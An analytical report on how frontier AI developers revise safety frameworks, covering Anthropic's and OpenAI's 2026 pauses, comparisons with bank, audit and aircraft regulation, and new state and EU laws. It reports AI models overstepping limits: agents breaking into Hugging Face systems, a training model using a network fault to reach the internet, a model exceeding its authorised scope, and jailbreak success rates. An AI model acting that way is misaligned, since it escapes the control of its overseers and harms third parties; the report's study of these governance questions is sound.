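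Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that it will make coordination among companies and governments harder. In a second article, Mowshowitz describes the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Williams and Freund are less troubled, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause and the old policy had an escape clause. But they agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and didn't correct it, which could have misled people who didn't know about the clause.

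The rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological risks and a passage that listed cyber operations as an ability under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the policy. Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which could complete a long simulated network attack.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

A competitor clause lets a developer change its safeguards in response to rival developers. Anthropic's clause has become broader. In the first version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0, it could do so if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it would also have to make a case to the US government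 for regulation.

Before version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards for future models and will adopt stronger ones if other developers do, or if it has a clear lead.

The starting point can decide the outcome even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two companies each want strong safeguards if the other has them and weak ones if it doesn't. Neither wants to change once both have strong safeguards or both have weak ones. Under the old rule, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and a rival with the same preferences could join it, whereas under the new rule each may wait for the other to move. The rule change matters less if the rival would never have adopted strong safeguards, because Anthropic could have used its escape clause anyway.

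OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements on four conditions:

1. It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
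4. It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Only the second condition is easy for outsiders to check. The fourth allows a large reduction in safeguards. If a rival's safeguards stop half of all attackers, OpenAI could go from stopping 99% to stopping 60% and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition would have to prevent this, but it is weakest when a poorly protected rival model is already available, which is when the clause applies.

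OpenAI didn't invoke the clause in the statements on Astra it published in August and September 2026, so it has given outsiders little evidence of how it would interpret these conditions.

The same revision kept only the High and Critical levels, each tied to specific duties, which made the consequences of reaching a level clearer. OpenAI also moved persuasion out of the framework, so there is no longer a level of persuasive ability at which it has to hold back a model. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI may have considered harm from persuasion too gradual for a framework about sudden or irreversible damage, but it gave no separate reason for the move.

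### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

A framework's wording shows only what a company says it will do. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows how much its thresholds influenced decisions that delayed its work and cost it money. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several halts followed.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | Trigger | Role of a written threshold |
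|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face break-in | None cited |
| From 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | Tests couldn't rule out the Critical cyber level | Direct |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | The break-in and the Astra results | Disputed |
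| Until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Tougher safety and security requirements | Partial |
| 11 days from about 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model in training got past network controls | None cited |
| Autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model didn't yet meet OpenAI's safety standards | Indirect at most |

The August halt on Astra work is the best example of a written threshold changing a company's behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework.

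OpenAI has given different accounts of why it paused training for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited the Hugging Face break-in, the Astra results and rapid progress in its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the break-in to make its training systems more secure.

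The dates best fit the last account. On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, but said its largest run "remains on hold". If the pause was over by then, it began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. The Astra finding may have prolonged the wider slowdown, but it probably didn't start this pause.

OpenAI also combined its written threshold with judgement when it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser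 and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

One route to the Critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's public account describes only a few such systems, so the company either had more evidence than it published or read the threshold cautiously. A company determined to avoid the classification could have argued that two or three systems don't count as "many".

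OpenAI had more latitude in deciding that Astra was safe enough to release. On 1 September, 25 days after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level, it judged that the model's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In a test with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards, including filters and monitoring, and it limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. But the framework doesn't specify how often the combined safeguards may fail. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days before the Critical classification.

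The September halt had even less to do with a capability threshold. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a research model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The problem was that the model acted without permission. In 2025, OpenAI had classed related abilities, such as undermining safeguards and acting independently for long periods, as research topics and set no thresholds for them.

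The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. If GPT-6.1 Astra had Critical cyber abilities, the framework would have required safeguards against unauthorised actions. But the framework doesn't specify how often a model may exceed its scope, so the decision still depended on judgement.

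On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this.

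By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had apparently not published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December. Its practice has therefore become stricter than its main framework, but it can relax practices described only in blog posts more easily than commitments in the framework. The November post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions to move a model to the next stage, a weaker role than the framework gives it.

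### Anthropic's threshold and its delay

Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 suggests something similar. In August, the company said its safeguards prevented the kind of model behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its own protection against theft, and that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

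Between those dates, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, compares three versions of the company's filings with the US financial regulator. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

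The new determination didn't cause the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the 26 October filing already mentioned a recent decision to postpone pre-training for more than a month. Anthropic hadn't yet declared the threshold met. Its policy calls for broader records of AI development, better security and more alignment testing at the threshold, but doesn't require a pause. Anthropic completed one related project, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

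Even so, the determination counts against the idea that companies always interpret thresholds in their own favour. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't met the threshold, so it could have waited. Instead, it declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

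Anthropic's promise to pause had given it a reason not to declare a threshold met. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, and within nine months the company declared the threshold met. The change in incentives could explain the declaration, but so could real acceleration or the legal risk of misleading investors shortly before a stock market listing. Zinner found the declaration in a regulatory filing but found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

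Tech Trenches also questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could confirm the delay, since the company controls both the original date and the new one. The same criticism applies to most of OpenAI's pauses. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a filing carries legal risk. An evaluator with access to the training schedule could determine whether the delay was real.

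### Learning, competition or faster progress

Developers may rewrite their frameworks because they have learned that a rule doesn't work, a rule would put them behind their rivals, or their models have improved faster than they anticipated. All three reasons can apply to the same revision, but they lead to different expectations about whether commitments will last.

| | Learning | Competition | Faster progress |
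|---|---|---|---|
| When revisions come | After a test or procedure fails | When a promise would cost a lead or revenue | When models approach a threshold |
| What changes | Methods and wording, in either direction | Expensive promises become weaker | Outdated levels, in either direction |
| If rivals accepted the same duty | Little effect | Company restores the promise | Little effect |

When Anthropic removed its threshold for entry-level research, the company had learned that its tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed the threshold. The threshold was also becoming burdensome, and Anthropic's models were approaching it. Any of these could explain the removal, so the timing of a revision is, on its own, weak evidence of the developer's reason for it.

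What version 3.0 kept and dropped points more clearly to competition as an explanation. If ambiguous thresholds had been the only problem, Anthropic could have written better ones and kept its promise to pause. Instead, it kept protections it already had and turned burdensome future ones into recommendations. It also cited rivals as one of its reasons.

Anthropic is under financial pressure to release models quickly. More than 80% of its revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A six-week delay is long for a company that depends so heavily on recent models. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. Google has a large advertising business to fall back on, which may be one reason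 it could tighten its framework while Anthropic loosened parts of its own, though two companies are too few to establish this.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November could increase the pressure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. The first evidence is mildly reassuring, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it publicised its training delay, eleven days after the listing. But a stock index was adding the company the same day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

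Competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but it could help explain why developers copy safeguards that are visible and not too burdensome. It gives less reason to hope for a pause, which would be far more burdensome.

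OpenAI's rewrite is more consistent with learning and faster progress. The July and September incidents showed the company that its framework covered too little of what models might do during training, and it responded with stricter measures. Competition may still affect how long these last. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards.

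Better records would help distinguish between the explanations. A company could state in advance which test results would lead it to change a threshold. Evaluators could compare the dates of internal drafts, test results and rivals' releases. If a company drafted a weaker threshold before the test that supposedly discredited the old one, learning would not convincingly explain the change.

The last row of the table gives the most direct test. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI now proposes common capability thresholds, which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. The White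 House accord offers an earlier test, because its signatories are due to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If those standards are shared and include protections that Anthropic now only recommends, Anthropic will no longer be able to cite the other signatories as a reason for leaving those protections out of its own commitments.

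## What happened in other industries where firms chose their own controls

OpenAI's proposal for common thresholds and the minimum standards due under the White House accord would both reduce AI developers' freedom to choose their own controls. Banks, listed companies, factories and aircraft makers have had similar freedom for much longer, under laws that set some requirements and leave other decisions to the firm.

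| Case | What the firm chooses | What the authority fixes | Who checks | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Its model for estimating risk | The minimum capital for a given amount of risk | Supervisors, who approve the models | Defaults and losses on loans |
| Company accounts | Its controls against error and fraud | A yearly assessment and a standard for auditors | Outside auditors, whom a separate body inspects | Corrections to published accounts |
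| Pollution planning | Its goals and methods | A duty to review production and write a plan | State regulators | Reported releases of toxic chemicals |
| Aircraft certification | The design, and part of the evidence that it is safe | Safety rules | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's own staff | Accidents |

In all four cases, the firm knows its own business better than the authority does. The cases differ mainly in how quickly an outsider can find out that a firm judged badly.

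### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a body of banking supervisors from around the world, writes international rules that set a minimum for this ratio:

capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets

Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and other investments, with riskier ones counting for more. Basel I, the first version of the rules, set the weights for broad types of loan. Basel II let large banks estimate the risk with their own models, with their supervisors' approval. A bank that rates its loans as safer reports a higher capital ratio without raising any money, much as an AI developer that rates its model as less capable avoids the cost of stronger safeguards.

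For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 32 large banks rated borrowers from the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. They estimated how likely each borrower was to default. Banks that used the most advanced type of model also estimated what share of the loan they would lose in a default. Banks rated only borrowers they already had dealings with, so their estimates probably matched the ones they used in practice. Because the borrowers were the same, differences in the estimates came almost entirely from the practices of banks and their supervisors rather than from differences in risk.

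The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but not on how risky each borrower was. The table gives the spread in risk weights, measured as the standard deviation across banks of each bank's typical difference from the median. The last two columns show how much of the spread would remain if all the banks used the same estimate of one input.

| Borrowers | Spread | With the same default estimates | With the same loss estimates |
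|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 110% | 57% | 31% |
| Banks | 43% | 31% | 24% |
| Companies | 22% | 16% | 14% |

The banks disagreed most about governments, which rarely default and so provide little evidence. The gap is partly due to the very low default estimates for governments, which make a small absolute difference large in percentage terms. But the banks' estimates of the share of a loan they would lose in a default also varied widely, and for many governments the middle half of these estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. Required capital rises in proportion to this estimate, so a bank that expects to lose 50% of a defaulted loan needs two and a half times as much capital as one that expects to lose 20%.

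The Committee then calculated how this would affect the ratios that banks report. If every bank reported 10% and then switched to the median estimates, one would fall to 7.8% and another would rise to 11.8%, while 22 of the 32 would stay within one percentage point of 10%. The calculation assumes that the listed borrowers were typical of each bank's lending to governments, banks and companies, and it leaves all other lending unchanged.

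In a wider set of more than 100 banks, differences in the riskiness of loans explained up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights. The remaining quarter or more came from differences in practice. The Committee also warned that nobody knows the true level of risk, so a bank far from the median isn't necessarily wrong.

In December 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of a test in which seventeen banks calculated the capital needed for identical trading portfolios. For the broadest portfolio, the results ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Supervisors multiply the results of some of these models by at least 3, but the range stayed the same when the Committee used exactly 3 for every bank, so the extremes came from the banks' own modelling. Giving the banks common settings, such as the length of the price history they used, removed only about a third of the variation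 in one of the main measures.

The Committee didn't want identical models, because the financial system could become less stable if all banks measured risk in the same way. Its evidence also somewhat supports the idea that firms learn. Results from one fairly new type of model varied much less in this test than in the previous one, and the Committee thought this might be because banks' practices had matured.

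Banks have an advantage over AI developers because they can eventually check their predictions against outcomes. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared estimates from 35 banks with how their loans to households and small businesses later performed. Averaged across the banks, the default estimates matched actual defaults reasonably well, but individual banks' estimates were often much further off, and some had no empirical support.

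### A floor under the banks' models

In December 2017 the Committee's oversight body agreed on a limit called the output floor, set at 72.5%, as the Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* explains. A bank may still use its own model, but the result can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give:

amount that counts = the larger of (own model) and (0.725 × standard method)

Suppose the standard method gives three banks risk-weighted assets of €100 billion each, and their own models give €50 billion, €65 billion and €90 billion. A floor of 72.5% of the standard figure raises the first two to €72.5 billion and leaves the third at €90 billion. This reduces the ratio of the highest figure to the lowest from 1.8 to about 1.24. The reform was partly a response to a loss of trust. According to the Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017), many people stopped believing banks' reported ratios at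 the height of the financial crisis.

If the bank at €50 billion has safer loans than the bank at €65 billion, the floor gives it no credit for them, and neither bank gains anything from making its model more accurate. The floor also works only if the standard method gives the same result for the same assets at every bank. The 2013 trading test included an older floor for certain complex investments, which the banks calculated partly from their own estimates. This floor varied more from bank to bank than any of the model results it was meant to limit. A common minimum for AI would have the same flaw if each developer supplied its own estimate of uplift or chose its own scaffold.

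In March 2026, American regulators proposed going further. Banks with at least $700 billion in assets would stop using their own models for credit risk, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq reports that the plan would also end the use of such models for operational risk, such as losses from fraud or failed systems, and that it rejects the output floor for market risk. The plan only partly reflects the regulators' judgment of the models. Their reasons included consistency across banks, but also a lighter burden for the largest banks, which now have to do two sets of calculations (OCC, 2026).

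### Company accounts under Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under section 404, each listed company designs its own controls against errors and fraud in its accounts, and its managers must assess every year whether those controls work. At larger companies an outside auditor must assess them too. The auditors follow a common standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which also inspects audit firms and can discipline them.

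The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reviews the evidence on how well this works. In one study of companies that had to correct their published accounts, auditors had given an adverse opinion on the controls of 34%, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. In another study, auditors had reported serious weaknesses before 36 of 127 cases of fraud (28%).

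Even with a common standard and inspections, auditors missed about two thirds of the companies with faulty accounts. These figures cover only those companies, so they don't show how often auditors raised false alarms. When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose 30 of 1,000 companies have faulty accounts and auditors flag 10 of them. If they also wrongly flag 5% of the other 970, they add about 49 false alarms, and only one flag in six is correct. This may be why an industry report that GAO cites found that weak controls were more common among companies that made major corrections but did not help predict which companies would make them.

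It is harder to tell whether the audits prevent errors. The table shows the average share of companies that made a material correction each year from 2014 to 2016.

| Type of company | Outside audit of controls | Share correcting accounts each year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | No | 2.5% |
| Medium | Yes | 2.7% |
| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed "emerging growth" companies | No | 4.0% |

The smallest companies did about as well without the audit as medium-sized ones did with it. Later figures look worse for exempt companies, which made 62% of corrections in 2023 but are only about half of the companies that file accounts. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the audit, because exempt companies are also smaller and often younger. The number of corrections is also an ambiguous measure, because better audits could lower it by preventing errors or raise it by exposing them.

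Companies don't always fix their controls after an adverse finding. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, which uses the software company's own data, found that 76% of management reports of ineffective controls in 2025 came from companies that had made such a report before. The audits also add to companies' expenses. GAO found that a company's audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost its exemption. That would be a tiny expense for an AI developer with billions in revenue, though a safety audit would probably cost much more. Concern about cost has helped to shrink the scheme over time. Frazier & Deeter's *SOX 404(b) Changes* reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has now proposed changes that could exempt many more companies from the outside audit.

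### Factories that had to plan but not to act

The closest match to a safety framework is a set of state laws on toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that adopted them. Each plant had to review how it made its products and develop its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not specify how plants should cut pollution or by how much. This is a nearly pure form of management-based regulation, and the theory behind it implies that a plant might write a plan and then not carry it out.

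Because some states adopted such laws and others didn't, Bennear could use the differences between them to evaluate the effect. The basic logic is

effect of the law = change in states with the law − change in states without it

Suppose average releases fall from 100 tonnes to 70 in states with the law and from 100 to 85 elsewhere. The law's estimated effect is a cut of 15 tonnes, not 30, because releases also fell by 15 tonnes in states without it. This estimate is wrong if releases were already following a different trend in the states that adopted the law, for example because their voters cared more about pollution.

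*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* uses similar variation, along with a 1990 federal act on pollution prevention. It reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect how much pollution plants release, and a significant effect from the federal act. This is evidence that a duty to plan is more than paperwork, but it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Plants are likely to find the cheapest improvements in their first plan, so an early fall in pollution may not continue.

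Plants also report their own releases. According to the working-paper version of the same study, closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A plant that expects an inspector has reason to report releases it would otherwise leave out, so its record can get worse even if it pollutes no more than before. AI developers face the same problem when they publish test results, because the developer that looks hardest for dangerous abilities is likely to report the most of them.

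### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of the work of certifying new aircraft to manufacturers, under a programme that Congress mandated. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives do this work on the FAA's behalf. They understand the aircraft better than a government inspector could, but Boeing pays them.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, killing 346 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

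Much of the investigation concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing didn't classify MCAS as critical to safety. Investigators concluded that Boeing had also played down how new the system was to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training, Good Morning America reported. Boeing's own classification therefore helped determine how closely the FAA examined the system.

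In 2016, an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including about MCAS activating repeatedly, but didn't pass them on to the regulator, the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's preliminary findings (2020) described conflicts of interest among these representatives and pressure on Boeing's staff to keep up production.

The aircraft had met the formal requirements, but the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called it "compliant and not safe". Boeing also had strong commercial reasons to get the design right, and the crashes cost it billions of dollars (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). The prospect of such losses evidently didn't outweigh more immediate pressures.

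The report came from the committee's majority staff, and the head of the FAA disputed its broadest conclusion, that the certification system was broken. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* quotes the FAA as saying that its processes have "consistently produced safe aircraft designs". Congress investigated this aircraft because it had crashed, so the case shows how delegated checking can fail but not how often it does. Even a system that usually works may be unacceptable if a single failure kills hundreds of people.

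### Which of these conditions AI development has

Firms' freedom to choose did least harm where outsiders could see the results, compare firms on a common test, inspect them and punish them. AI development partly meets the first condition. Developers can count how often users get past their safeguards, and cybercrime leaves a long record, but there is almost no record of biological attacks. The banks' risk estimates differed most for governments, which rarely default, so developers' judgements will probably differ most about the rarest and worst outcomes. The comparison understates the danger from AI in one respect, because nobody can reverse a pandemic, whereas a bank can survive a bad loan and a company can correct its accounts.

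AI does not yet have a common test like the Basel exercise. In such a test, several developers could each classify the same downloadable model under their own frameworks. This would separate differences in testing from differences between models, which existing comparisons mix together. If one company placed the model above its biology threshold and another placed it below, the disagreement would have to come from their thresholds or their methods.

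The exercise would be less reliable for AI than for banks. A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, whereas a borrower's finances are the same whichever bank assesses them. The model may also behave differently if it detects the test, and developers might work harder on a public exercise than on their own releases. The Basel Committee reduced a similar risk by using borrowers the banks already dealt with and by visiting 12 of the banks. In the trading test, common settings removed only about a third of the variation. A rule that fixed the number of attempts and the computing budget for AI tests could likewise leave large differences in scaffolds and scoring.

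Financial auditors also have accounting rules that define what an error is, while AI evaluators have no accepted method. If financial auditors miss two thirds of bad cases even with these rules, early AI auditors are unlikely to do better.

Under the voluntary commitments, AI developers are inspected only when they invite it. The National Law Review notes that the accord's layers of control follow a pattern already common in finance and among listed companies. However, the accord has no equivalent of the Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors. The article suggests that regulators could later set minimum standards for auditors' independence, methods and reports.

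The Boeing case suggests that legal powers aren't enough if the firm controls what the inspector learns. Boeing's classification of MCAS affected how closely the FAA examined it. Similarly, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only after the company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo Research can interview. Unlike Boeing's representatives, these evaluators don't work for the company they examine, so they can report problems more freely but are less likely to hear about them. An evaluator would be in a stronger position if it could choose which models to examine and if the developer's staff could contact it directly.

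Voluntary commitments most clearly lack penalties. In a sample of 55 cases that the Securities and Exchange Commission brought over accounting violations in 2022 and 2023, GAO found that 47 involved weak controls or materially misleading statements. A developer that breaks a commitment it made in Seoul risks its reputation, but the commitments impose no fine.

The output floor discourages optimism in a different way, by limiting what a bank can gain from a favourable estimate, and no one has to prove that the estimate was dishonest. An equivalent for AI would be a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain size. Developers could add safeguards but not argue for fewer. Banking regulators could base their floor on a standard method because they had been prescribing risk weights since Basel I. AI regulators would have to invent a standard method first, and a model's size is a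 much cruder guide to its danger than the type of loan is to a bank's risk.

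## What changes when the law requires a framework but not its contents

Lawmakers use the amount of computation used to train a model only to decide which developers a law covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the California and New York laws apply above 10²⁶. The largest developers above these thresholds must assess and reduce severe risks, but they still decide for themselves what counts as dangerous.

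The EU's duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers can meet them by following a Code of Practice, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may also choose another method. The European Commission expects the Code's safety chapter to matter only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch". New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment moved the act closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027,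 according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

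| | EU Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Expert-level help with the same weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control | Same as California | Catastrophic risks, on the model of the other two states |
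| Thresholds | Developer's own, but measurable and based on capabilities | Developer's own | Developer's own | On the model of the other two states |
| Test methods | State-of-the-art elicitation, with 20 business days as a guide | None prescribed | None prescribed | On the model of the other two states |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | Developer describes how it uses third parties | Same as California | Yearly independent audit of compliance from 2028 |
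| Publication | Full documents go to regulators; the public gets a summary where necessary | Framework, plus a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Same as California | Framework, reports on new models, and information about audits |
| Penalties | Commission can demand information or access, or recall a model | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | Civil penalties |

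California's and the EU's lists of risks look similar but differ in what they cover. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) limits catastrophic risks to single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model through each stage of a $2 billion attack, the harm seems to fall outside the definition. The EU's category includes making such attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers this one. A developer could therefore leave human-led attacks out of its California framework but not out of its European one.

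### The Code's procedure

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with severe risks. A company that signs it takes these steps before it releases a covered model:

1. It lists the risks. The four in the table are compulsory, and the company adds any others it finds in its own review of dangers to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society.
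2. It writes scenarios for each risk and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".
3. It divides each of the four compulsory risks into tiers, the Code's term for thresholds. The tiers must depend on what a model can do, be measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.
4. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable.
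5. It tests the model and compares the results with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.
6. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, or restricts or withdraws the model, and assesses the risks again.

The company has to justify its choices to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It gives the Office its unredacted framework within five business days of final approval, as well as a report on each model. The report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It also includes all the relevant test results, the elicitation methods, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

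The company can hand over its report on the day it releases the model, so this isn't a licensing system. It can take up to 15 more business days if the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and gets an interim version immediately. The Office may therefore see the full evidence only after the public has the model.

The duty to justify does limit what a company can defend. Suppose a signatory sets a biology tier at an uplift of 2, measures 1.97 in a small trial and concludes that the model hasn't reached the tier. The Code requires a margin for uncertainty, so the company would have to explain to the Office what margin was left. But it could avoid the problem by setting the tier at 3, if it could argue that a model just below 3 was safe enough. The Code contains no figure the Office could use to reject that argument.

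Signatories must set their tiers in advance but may update their frameworks later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the advance requirement stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. However, a company that got an unwelcome result could still move the tier, record the reason in a changelog and notify the Office within five business days. The change would at least leave a dated record that the Office could question.

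### Where the Code is more exact

The Code regulates testing depth much more closely than thresholds. Testers must match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage, including tools, computing time and further training of the model. They need access to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code prescribes no number of attempts, but it suggests at least 20 business days for most tests and applies the same time standard to outside evaluators. OpenAI and Google reported giving outside testers at most two to three weeks, or 10 to 15 business days. This gives the Office a reason to ask about the shorter periods, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and testers can do some of the work without the model.

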